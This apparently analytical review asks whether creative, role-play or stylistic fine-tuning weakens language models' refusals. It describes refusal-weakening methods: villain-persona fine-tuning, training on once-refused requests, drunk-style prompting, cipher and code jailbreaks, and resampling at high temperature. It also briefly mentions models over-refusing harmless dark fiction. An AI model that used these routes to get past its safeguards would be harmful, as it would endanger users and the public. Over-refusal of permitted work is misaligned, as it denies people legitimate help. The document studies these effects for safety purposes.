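The evidence that safety investment makes refusals more reliable also has gaps. Panfilov and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose how much computing power they spend on safety training. Outsiders therefore infer investment largely from the defences that companies deploy. The institute's measure also covers the whole system, including any separate monitors, so a model that took seven hours to break might refuse no more reliably on its own than the one that took ten minutes.

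Investment could also distort the results of a study of creativity. A company with a large budget may build a model that writes better and also give it better defences. The model would then score well on both creativity and robustness, even if creative skill somewhat weakened its refusals.

### Separating creativity from general capability

Suppose a researcher runs the missing study on 21 models and finds a correlation of 0.45 between creativity and susceptibility to jailbreaks, just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But suppose general capability correlates at 0.8 with creativity and 0.5 with susceptibility. Those two relationships would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 between creativity and susceptibility, even if creativity had no effect of its own.

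A partial correlation removes the part of each measure that capability predicts and correlates what remains. With *C* for creativity, *S* for susceptibility and *G* for general capability,

*r*(*CS* given *G*) = [*r*(*CS*) − *r*(*CG*) × *r*(*SG*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*CG*)²) × (1 − *r*(*SG*)²)]

The example gives

(0.45 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √(0.36 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.52 ≈ 0.10

So the correlation that seemed to show a conflict falls to almost zero. A weak correlation might still exist, but a researcher would need nearly 800 models for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.10.

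The result depends a great deal on the creativity test. The table keeps the invented figures of 0.45 and 0.5 but uses the correlations with MMLU-Pro that Schapiro and colleagues measured:

| Creativity test | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Partial correlation with susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, ranked by user votes | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Writing, compared by a language model | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Combining unrelated concepts | 0.61 | 0.21 |
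| Stories with required elements | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Variety of answers (NoveltyBench) | −0.32 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the correction raises the correlation instead of lowering it. Models with varied answers tend to be less capable, so in this example they should also be less susceptible. A correlation that is still 0.45 would suggest a much stronger link between variety and weak refusals.

Capability can also hide a conflict between creativity and refusal. If more capable models are harder to break, as Panfilov and colleagues found, then *r*(*SG*) is negative. If *r*(*SG*) is −0.5 and *r*(*CG*) is 0.8, a raw correlation of zero between creativity and susceptibility becomes a partial correlation of 0.77 after controlling for capability. So a finding that models that write better are no easier to jailbreak would not settle the question either.

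Schapiro and colleagues show how much this adjustment can change a correlation. The Remote Associates Test asks for a single word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". Models' scores on it correlated with three creative-writing benchmarks at 0.62, 0.44 and 0.51. After the benchmarks were adjusted for MMLU-Pro, the correlations fell to 0.15, 0.08 and 0.28, none of them significant. A test that asks for ten unrelated nouns had higher correlations after the same adjustment, at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68. A real link between creativity and jailbreak susceptibility could likewise remain after adjustment.

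Adjusting for an exam score can also remove part of the creative skill under study, if writing well and passing the exam both depend on understanding what a reader wants. The adjustment does little to correct for differences in safety investment. Comparing models from one developer would reduce those differences, but few developers have released enough models for such a test. With six models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

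## Does training on role-play or unusual styles weaken refusal?

Researchers have trained models on role-play and on unusual styles, then measured their refusals. Neither of the two main role-play studies included a control copy trained on uncreative material, so the comparison has to rely on evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning.

### Ninety-five characters

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B, each to play a different character, on data from RoleBench, a public collection of instructions paired with characters' replies. The original model refused 98.46% of 520 harmful requests, while the copies refused 74.78% on average. Fine-tuning raised the average role-play score from 19.62 to 27.32.

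That score measures how much of a reply's wording matches a reference reply. Half of it compares answers to general instructions with plain reference answers, and the other half tests knowledge of the character. RoleBench also has a measure of speaking style, but Zhao and colleagues left it out because each copy had only one character to learn. The higher score therefore doesn't show that a reader would find the characters more convincing.

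The loss of refusals varied enormously between characters:

| Character | Harmful requests refused after training |
|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street* | 23.5% |
| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Stephen Hawking, the physicist | 88.9% |
| Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler | 94.0% |

All four copies started from the same model and learned from the same kind of data, so the role-play format can't explain the gap of 70 percentage points between the Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine copies. The Queen Catherine copy still refused nearly as often as the original model. How much a model's refusals weaken seems to depend mainly on which character it learns to play.

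Part of the gap may come from how Zhao and colleagues counted refusals. They had GPT-4o check only whether each reply explicitly rejected the request. In one of their examples, a user asks about giving a parent something poisonous, and the Gaston copy replies with a boastful joke that contains no usable information. Zhao and colleagues' method wouldn't count that reply as a refusal, but Xie and colleagues' would. A sneering villain probably jokes like this more often than a dignified queen does, which would make the villains seem to lose more refusals than they did. But some of the lost refusals were real, as in another example where the Hawking copy gives brief advice about materials for home-made ammunition.

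### Keeping the character and the refusals

Zhao and colleagues also propose a remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It looks for the training examples most likely to damage safety and limits how far the model can change on them.

To find those examples, they run the original model in three ways: with no special instructions, with a description of the character, and with the same description plus instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. They then measure how probable each version finds the reply *y* that the training data give to an instruction *x*. Every example gets two scores:

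*s*_role = log [π_role(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

*s*_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

Here π_ref is the probability from the model with no special instructions, π_role is the probability with the character description, and π_unsafe is the probability with both the character description and the unsafe instructions. SaRFT selects an example as "harmful" if *s*_role < *s*_unsafe.

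Both scores divide by the same π_ref, so it cancels, and the rule selects an example whenever π_unsafe is greater than π_role. This happens when adding the unsafe instructions to the character description makes the reply more likely. Suppose a reply has a probability of one in a million with no instructions, one in 1,000 with the character description and one in 500 with both. Its scores are 6.9 and 7.6, so SaRFT selects it. If the unsafe instructions had lowered the probability to one in 5,000, the second score would be 5.3 and SaRFT would not select it.

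The label "harmful" is relative, and a selected reply may be harmless. The rule selected about 40% of Freddy Krueger's examples and 41% of Gaston's, compared with 27% of Queen Catherine's and 20% of Hawking's. Gaston's selected replies were more abrasive and exaggerated than his other replies. Hawking's selected replies showed less of his character than his others did, which suggests that playing him faithfully helps keep the model safe.

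Training then minimises a combined loss:

*L* = *L*_CE + λ*L*_KL

The first term, cross-entropy, covers all the examples and is low when the model assigns high probability to the character's replies. The second term covers only the selected examples and penalises drift from the original model, measured by relative entropy. Zhao and colleagues chose the second term's weight, λ, separately for each character and model.

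They tested SaRFT on ten characters, four mostly good, four mostly bad and two mixed, in three models. These are the averages when training could change all the weights:

| Model | Training | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 21.50 | 95.06% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary role-play | 26.62 | 72.97% |
| Llama-3-8B | SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 18.84 | 94.31% |
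| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary role-play | 26.44 | 81.31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SaRFT | 26.33 | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 19.91 | 98.10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary role-play | 28.58 | 91.44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SaRFT | 28.69 | 95.15% |

The share of lost refusals that SaRFT recovers is

(SaRFT − ordinary) / (original − ordinary)

For Llama-3, SaRFT avoids about 64% of the refusal loss caused by ordinary training, calculated as (87.08 − 72.97) / (95.06 − 72.97). The share is about 82% for Qwen2.5 and 56% for Gemma-2. Role-play scores hardly differ between the two methods, so at least half of the lost refusals were unnecessary for the role-play gain, as far as these scores can measure that gain.

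Zhao and colleagues achieved about 70% of SaRFT's improvement in Llama-3 by applying the second loss term to randomly chosen examples. The model then refused 82.86% of harmful requests, although its role-play score fell to 25.64. This suggests that much of the damage came from the model drifting away from its original behaviour in general, and less from especially villainous lines.

The results were different with LoRA, which uses less compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. With LoRA, SaRFT recovered between 87% and 91% of the lost refusals but reduced the role-play gain by between 14% and 20%. A cruder remedy, which adjusts word choice while the model is writing, brought Llama-3's refusals back to 94.48% but cut the role-play gain by more than half. So there is a trade-off, but its size depends heavily on the method.

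### Role-play training and jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models with five existing jailbreak methods. When training could change all the weights, ordinary role-play training lowered the average refusal rate in only one of the three models. It fell from 78.80% to 46.10% in Llama-3, but rose from 45.60% to 47.34% in Qwen2.5 and from 30.40% to 35.94% in Gemma-2. (Gemma's five separate scores average 33.94%, which is still a rise.)

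This looks like good news for role-play, but two of the five methods hide the request in a cipher or in program code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training made the models worse at decoding such requests, in which case they only look safer. Averaging only the other three methods gives a less encouraging picture:

| Model | Refused before role-play training | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
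| Llama-3-8B | 96.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.3% | 30.5% |

Refusals now fall in all three models, though only slightly in Qwen2.5, where one of the three scores rose. The decoding explanation is still a guess, because nobody tested whether the models had lost the ability to decode. It also fits Llama-3 poorly, since that model became less likely to refuse requests in cipher. With LoRA, the average over all five methods fell in two of the three models.

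### Role-play with difficult users

Role-play training can also be followed by better scores on safety tests. Kuaishou, a Chinese video and games company, describes one case in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026). It built small models to play characters in a game, starting from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

To make the training data, the developers wrote 25 characters, each with a version for male players and a version for female players. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a smaller model played ten kinds of user. Before many of the user's turns, the developers temporarily instructed the user model to behave in a certain way, such as being uncooperative, changing the subject or trying to manipulate the character. The conversations lasted 5 to 25 turns. The game models therefore learned from examples in which a user put pressure on a character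 and Claude wrote the character's response.

After this fine-tuning, the developers used reinforcement learning to reward replies with the right format, a reasonable length and little repetition. In the last stage they took a fresh copy of the original Qwen3 and trained it on its own replies, with the role-play model as its teacher. Han and colleagues used a similar method to extend refusals to new frames, but here the teacher supplied the role-play skill. The main results for the larger model, on 100-point scales, were:

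| Stage | Adversarial score | Refusal of sexual requests | Character consistency in the game | General tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.49 | 95.20 | 85.14 | 24.83 |
| Role-play fine-tuning | 73.51 | 97.87 | 90.92 | 12.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.68 | 98.16 | 90.61 | 12.55 |
| End of training | 79.37 | 97.87 | 92.08 | 24.78 |

The adversarial score rose by 31 points in the stage most like Zhao and colleagues' training, and the characters became more consistent. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31.53 to 70.90 in the same stage. Character consistency in the larger model barely changed outside the game's world.

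But Kuaishou defines its adversarial score as whether the model keeps to its character and behavioural norms when a user tries to talk it out of them. A model could pass by staying in character without facing a request for dangerous help, so the score measures something different from the refusal rates in Zhao and colleagues' study. The sexual-content test is closer to a refusal test, but the original model already scored 95.20, which left little room for improvement. Refusal of sensitive political topics rose from 81.95 to 97.39, although much political discussion isn't harmful. Kuaishou doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from the model becoming more cautious in general.

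The two studies also used very different training examples. RoleBench pairs single instructions with replies, and Zhao and colleagues' ordinary training included nothing to preserve refusals. Kuaishou's data contained long conversations, some with hostile users, and the replies came from Claude, a commercial model with its own safety training. The Qwen3 models may therefore have learned some of Claude's refusals along with its acting. Kuaishou didn't train a comparison model without the hostile users, so we can't tell how much those users contributed.

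Role-play fine-tuning also made the model worse at recognising when none of the available tools fits a request. Its score on the part of the tool-use test that checks this fell from 79.69 to 8.96, then returned to 81.62 after later training. A model can evidently become better at resisting pressure on its character while becoming much worse at declining in another setting, but later training can repair such losses and keep the role-play gains.

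Kuaishou repeated the training on the newer Qwen3.5-9B but didn't get the same gains. That model already stayed in character very consistently, and the developers suspect that their training examples had become outdated. The results may therefore be weak evidence about current models.

#### Testing the effect of the users

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested the users' contribution more directly, though for a warm conversational style and not for fiction. They fine-tuned four small models on several sets of supportive conversations, matched in size. One set, the low-agreeableness set, had blunt and sceptical users. They then asked the models 300 harmful questions and counted how many they answered:

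| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary empathetic conversations | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Conversations with blunt users | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |

Training on ordinary empathetic conversations weakened refusals in three of the four models, while training on the set with blunt users left all four safer than before. The two sets came from different sources, so something other than the users could have caused the difference. Cheung and Yang therefore rewrote one collection of general conversations in several ways. Making only the users disagreeable recovered much of the lost safety, but the models' replies lost their extra warmth. When the rewritten replies were also warm and calming, the models became warmer than the originals and still answered fewer harmful questions.

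Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth weakens refusals because it usually appears alongside agreement in training data. In ordinary supportive conversations, the warm speaker nearly always agrees, so the model learns warmth and agreement together. If the data also show someone being kind to a difficult person without giving in, the model can learn the two separately. Fiction might work similarly, since stories in which characters always do what others ask would teach obedience along with characterisation.

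The refusal counts are a serious weakness in this evidence. Cheung and Yang counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of about 30 phrases such as "I'm sorry". A calming style probably uses such phrases more often, even in replies that go on to help. Their own example of a warm refusal includes an apology, a claim not to understand a request about torture, and an offer to help if the user explains further. Only three of the eight comparisons on the rewritten general conversations were significant after correction for multiple tests, although five of eight were significant in a second experiment with mental-health conversations.

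*Beyond Refusal Patterns* proposes training a safety-minded role into a model through supervised fine-tuning. The same basic method weakened refusals in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so the method doesn't determine whether training weakens or strengthens refusals.

### Other kinds of fine-tuning

If ordinary, uncreative training weakens refusals just as much, role-play is only one example of a general problem. Earlier research suggested that it might. He, Xia and Henderson found in 2024 that the harmless training examples that weakened refusals most were often lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, which have little in common with role-play.

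More recent results are less consistent. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers. They chose the version of each model that did best on its task, as a developer would, and tested it on 1,840 unsafe requests. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, judged the replies. The table shows the percentage it judged harmful:

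| Training data | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The two highest figures are misleading. After multiple-choice training, the Qwen models often answered the safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some of the other multiple-choice and yes-or-no results may have the same problem. Without the two Qwen figures, harmful replies became more common in nine cases and less common in five, and only one increase was larger than three percentage points. Training on mathematics made the Qwen-4B model much safer and the other three slightly less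 safe.

The results also depended on the set of unsafe requests and on the judge. After mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on one set and more on another. A second judge, which measured compliance rather than harm, gave higher rates than Llama Guard and sometimes showed the opposite trend.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the training data and then improved. Zhao and colleagues trained their role-play models for a single pass, so they may have measured refusals near their lowest point. The comparison is uncertain because Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only LoRA and didn't train on role-play. Still, a test with longer training could show whether the villains' refusals return.

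*Safety offsets and dark fiction*

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why only some harmless data weaken refusals. In the experiments, ordinary harmless data barely affected refusals, but training a model to answer harmless requests it had initially refused made it more willing to answer harmful ones. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (openly harmful help), Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.13 after ordinary training, 2.82 after training on the harmless requests it used to refuse, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful material.

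This matters for creative training because safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless dark fiction. A developer who wants better thrillers might collect menacing but harmless scenes that the model declines to write, then train it to write them. Even if every scene passed a content check, the training might weaken refusals of harmful requests. Training on villains' lines could have the same effect if the default assistant resists saying them, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues didn't test fiction, so this is only a plausible extension of their finding. If it is correct, developers would need to include refusals of harmful requests in the training data alongside the dark scenes, so that the model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

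*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning shifts and distorts the internal representations that control refusal. It also reports that protecting these representations during training keeps attack success rates close to the original model's, while the model still performs competitively on its new task. These findings concern fine-tuning in general, but if they hold for role-play too, developers may be able to protect refusals without removing villains from the training data.

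Fiction doesn't seem to be uniquely dangerous, but the control evidence doesn't show that it is harmless. Ordinary tasks rarely weakened refusal nearly as much as in the Freddy Krueger copy. However, the studies used different models, judges and lengths of training, so subtracting the effect of mathematics from the effect of role-play wouldn't isolate the effect of fiction.

### Writing like a drunk person

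*In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) studied drunk writing, a style that is unusual but not fictional. The researchers, at the University of New South Wales, collected about 64,000 messages from two websites, written by people who were drunk or wrote as if they were. They made models write in this style by asking them to, by fine-tuning them on about 57,000 of the messages, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded drunk-sounding text. They then tested five models, all now old, on 100 harmful requests.

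| Model | Asked to write in the style | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | Not tested |

These figures are the shares of harmful requests that the models answered. The rise in Llama-2-7B was probably large, since that model answered none of the plain harmful requests in Al Hasan and Biswas's main test. Markovic (2026), in *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets*, reports that Mistral answered 90% of harmful requests when asked to write in that style. That figure is harder to interpret, because Mistral models answer many harmful requests without any special style.

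Fine-tuning had a larger effect than a request in the prompt. However, Shetty and colleagues also put an instruction in the prompt when they tested the fine-tuned models, so the results don't show how often those models would answer a harmful request without that instruction.

The training seems to have affected judgement more broadly. In one test, a model reads about someone sharing a secret and must decide whether another person may pass it on. According to Markovic, GPT-4 approved of revealing the secret in 6% of cases normally, 54% when asked to write as if drunk and 75% after fine-tuning. The results suggest that the models picked up a careless attitude as well as the spelling, although the test didn't involve harmful requests in the usual sense.

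Shetty and colleagues trained some models on ordinary conversations with added spelling mistakes, and these models answered far fewer harmful requests than the ones trained on drunk messages. This makes it unlikely that further training alone explains the result. Asking a model to make spelling mistakes, or to act sober but uninhibited, also generally had less effect than asking it to write as if drunk. These findings cast doubt on Information Age's *UNSW researchers got AI 'drunk'* (2026), which presents the study as evidence that even a seemingly cosmetic change, such as a new style or persona, weakens a model's safeguards.

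Insults and abuse in the training data weren't the main cause of the harmful attitude either. A toxicity classifier flagged about 11,000 of the training messages, but removing them slightly increased the number of harmful requests the model answered. Shetty and colleagues conclude that messy language and loosened inhibition together cause the effect.

But a toxicity filter looks for offensive language, and a cheerful message about a reckless decision can pass it. The remaining messages may still have taught the models that the writer doesn't care about consequences. In that case the drunk writer resembles Zhao and colleagues' villains, and the models' refusals weakened mainly because of the character they learned rather than the odd spelling. Training another copy of the models on the same messages rewritten in sober, correct prose would show how much of the effect came from the messages'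 content rather than their style.

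## Does safety training cost creativity, and does restoring variety cost safety?

Safety training might make a model a worse writer even if good writing doesn't weaken its refusals. Restoring a model's lost variety might weaken its refusals even if safety training didn't cause the loss. Only the second effect would support the claim that creativity weakens refusals, but researchers have measured the first more thoroughly.

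### Playing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well language models play characters who lie, manipulate and hurt people. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters from 325 fictional scenes, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each tested model received a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to act the part.

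A language model then listed every lapse from the character's traits and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the worst single severity and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. Suppose a character speaks ten times, with one lapse of severity 3 and another of severity 2. The score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7.

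| Moral level | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Nearly three-quarters of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. The pattern was much the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing it. Letting models reason before answering didn't help them play villains.

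The total fall is 0.59 points, roughly the amount deducted for one extra severity point per character or added for four turns of dialogue. Models that gave villains four fewer turns would therefore show about the same fall with no extra lapses, and the averages alone can't rule this out.

### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues argue that models struggle to imitate dishonest, unhelpful people because safety training teaches them to be honest and helpful. As evidence, they note that models received an average penalty of 3.41 for negative traits and 3.16 for positive ones. But loyalty had the highest average penalty of the ten most common traits, and safety training gives a model no obvious reason to avoid loyal characters. The average penalty was 3.74 for loyal villains and 3.43 for loyal paragons, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains.

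The ranking of models is also limited evidence that safety training makes them worse at playing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18, which Yi and colleagues link to the Claude family's strong safety training, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lower. The drop in scores from flawed but good characters to egoists was also larger for Qwen3-Max (0.65) and Grok 4 (0.56) than for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.45). Villain scores have almost no correlation (about 0.04) with scores on Arena, which ranks models by user votes, so playing villains seems to be a different skill from pleasing users in chat.

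In one fantasy scene, a scheming queen tries to gain entry to a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 had the pair trade insults and physical threats. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. This is possible, but subtle manipulation is also harder to write, because the writer has to keep track of what each character knows, wants and pretends.

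A shortage of villains in the training data is a less likely explanation. In the full collection that Yi and colleagues drew their test from, only 2.6% of characters are villains, but 27.5% are egoists, more than the share who are paragons. If other fiction is similar, models have trained on plenty of egoists and still play them badly. The rater could also be part of the explanation, since a language model with its own safety training might recognize only a narrow range of behavior as selfish.

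Yi and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in size, data and much else, rather than varying only the safety training. To test their explanation, a researcher would need copies of one model with and without safety training, and readers to compare the villains. Zhao and colleagues' role-play fine-tuning gives some indirect evidence, because their models could keep most of their refusals without scoring lower on role-play, although the score measured only overlap with reference replies. OpenAI's published rules on fiction don't require characters to be honest, so if safety training does make villains less deceitful, this is probably a side effect that developers could try to remove.

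The benchmark doesn't measure refusals, so we can't infer from GLM-4.6's skill at portraying villains whether it refuses dangerous requests more or less reliably than Claude.

### Where variety disappears

Safety training might also make a model's stories more alike. Post-trained models give a narrower range of answers than pretrained ones, but post-training teaches many things besides safety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this narrowing in Olmo 3, an open model with a published copy from each stage of post-training. They generated 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

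The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety. The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Which training stage reduces variety the most depends on the data. The Think model learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models, and nearly all of its loss came during instruction tuning. Instruct started from the instruction-tuned Think model and trained on examples from more sources. This second round restored some variety, but preference optimisation then removed most of that gain. Other copies skipped the first two stages, training only with reinforcement learning, and kept 93% of the original variety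 on average.

Post-training made the models' fiction much less varied. Sixteen stories from the pretrained model had the variety of about 6.9 completely different stories, while sixteen from Think or Instruct had the variety of about 2.6. Think's word choice became more varied, so it was telling similar stories in different words. But a language-model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The copies that skipped two training stages kept practically all of the variety in their stories but won only about half of these comparisons. Much of the training that made the stories more alike therefore seems to have improved them as well.

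#### Why raters make models predictable

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation that has nothing to do with safety. People tend to prefer familiar text, so their ratings reward typical answers even when other answers are just as good. Zhang and colleagues model the reward for a reply *y* to a prompt *x* as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*)

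where *r*_true is the reply's real merit and π_ref is its probability under the pretrained model. A positive α means that raters favour replies the pretrained model already found likely. Using 6,874 pairs of replies with equal ratings for correctness, they estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another.

Preference training usually also penalises drift from an earlier model, with a strength β. Among replies of equal merit, the best policy under these two pressures is

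π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three equally good story ideas have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before training. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.3, γ is 3, so training cubes the probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 17% and 5%. The first idea now dominates, although no rater thought it was better than the others.

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety in poems by Tulu 3, another open model. It fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation nearly halved the variety that remained, but more than two-thirds of the total loss came before it, so biased ratings can't be the whole explanation.

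#### Favourites from pretraining

Some of the narrowing may begin in pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 already gave very similar answers to open-ended questions right after instruction tuning. Later training stages made the answers only slightly more alike.

They then trained a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five topics they planned to test, so the model learned the format of a metaphor but not what to compare those topics to. It still clearly favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. For example, it tended to compare time to a river.

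Adding one training example that used the model's favourite comparison raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one that compared the topic to food had no such effect. After training on a single comparison between time and a sandwich, the model still chose a river 48% of the time. Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but can't introduce one. This is too strong, because five to seven copies of the food metaphor, less than 1% of the training examples, were enough to teach it.

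They also found that pretrained models favour certain outputs under some prompts, even without post-training. Karouzos and colleagues may have found so much variety in the pretrained Olmo because a pretrained model has to predict what kind of text it is continuing, and different predictions produce different stories. Post-training, or a prompt that imitates it, removes much of that uncertainty. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *The Price of Format* that current prompting conventions can suppress variety by themselves.

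#### Reversing the collapse

Fine-tuning can bring variety back if it uses enough varied human answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by collision probability, *C*, which is the chance that two replies to the same prompt match. With ten equally likely answers, *C* is 1/10. They prove that

|*C*(target) − *C*(model)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

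where KL is the relative entropy between the human answers and the model's. If fine-tuning brings the relative entropy down to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates a varied population closely enough must therefore become about as varied as that population.

They tested this on four small models, using answers from three large surveys. Three of the models began with collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and all four came close to that level after enough fine-tuning. On programming problems, some models started out less varied than human programmers and others more varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

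Fortier and colleagues' sandwich example doesn't contradict this, since one odd example is very different from a large sample of human answers. But the evidence comes from survey answers and programs rather than fiction, and Skobelev and colleagues didn't test refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals, so a developer who restored variety this way would still need to test them.

#### The part played by safety data

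None of these studies isolates the effect of safety examples. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, compare whole mixtures of training data. Rios-Sialer (2026) says in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that how to make AI safe without making it homogenising "remains understudied".

Variety can clearly collapse without safety data. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on school mathematics problems, the Instruct version lost variety equal to 37% of the pretrained model's during reinforcement learning, apparently because rewarding correct answers concentrated the model on one way of solving them. The ratings Zhang and colleagues analysed were for helpfulness, and they still favoured typical text.

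Safety training seems to make refusals very uniform. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals on one set of harmful requests began with the same four words. This matters for creative writing only if the model's stories become more uniform too. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same mixture, except that one copy gets harmless requests and ordinary answers in place of the safety examples, and then comparing the variety of their fiction.

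### Two kinds of variety

A model's replies to a request can vary in whether they help and in what they say. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, and it divides in the same way:

*H*(reply) = *H*(decision) + *H*(reply given decision)

For a seriously harmful request, the first term, decision entropy, should be zero because the model should refuse every time. A model that refuses 95% of the time has a decision entropy of 0.29 bits, and that variety is of no use to writers. Writers need the second term to be high when they ask for something harmless.

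A method that raised only the second term would restore variety without reducing safety. Current methods rarely distinguish the two terms, so researchers need to measure how these methods affect refusals.

### Sampling temperature

The simplest way to get more varied text is to change how the model picks each word. At a temperature *T*, the model raises every word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely words more likely to be picked.

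The same change affects the start of a refusal. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model opens its reply with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the odds of 99 to 1 fall to their square root, about 10 to 1, so "Sure" appears about 9% of the time. The model may still refuse after saying "Sure", but more of its replies begin as if it will comply.

Researchers found in 2023 that changing sampling settings could weaken refusals in open models. Howard and colleagues measured the effect in seven open models, including recent ones from the Qwen and Gemma families. They recorded which of 2,650 prompts each model refused when it always picked the most likely word, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the refusals remained.

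Not all of the other 8.1% were harmful answers, because Howard and colleagues also counted a refusal as lost if the reply turned into gibberish, and some of the refused prompts were harmless. For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the high-temperature samples were harmful.

Repeated attempts have a larger effect. Across the ten samples, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that didn't refuse. If each sample had an independent 8.1% chance of losing the refusal, 57% of prompts would have lost it at least once. The observed rates are lower partly because they exclude gibberish, but they also suggest that the failures are concentrated in prompts that a model only narrowly refuses.

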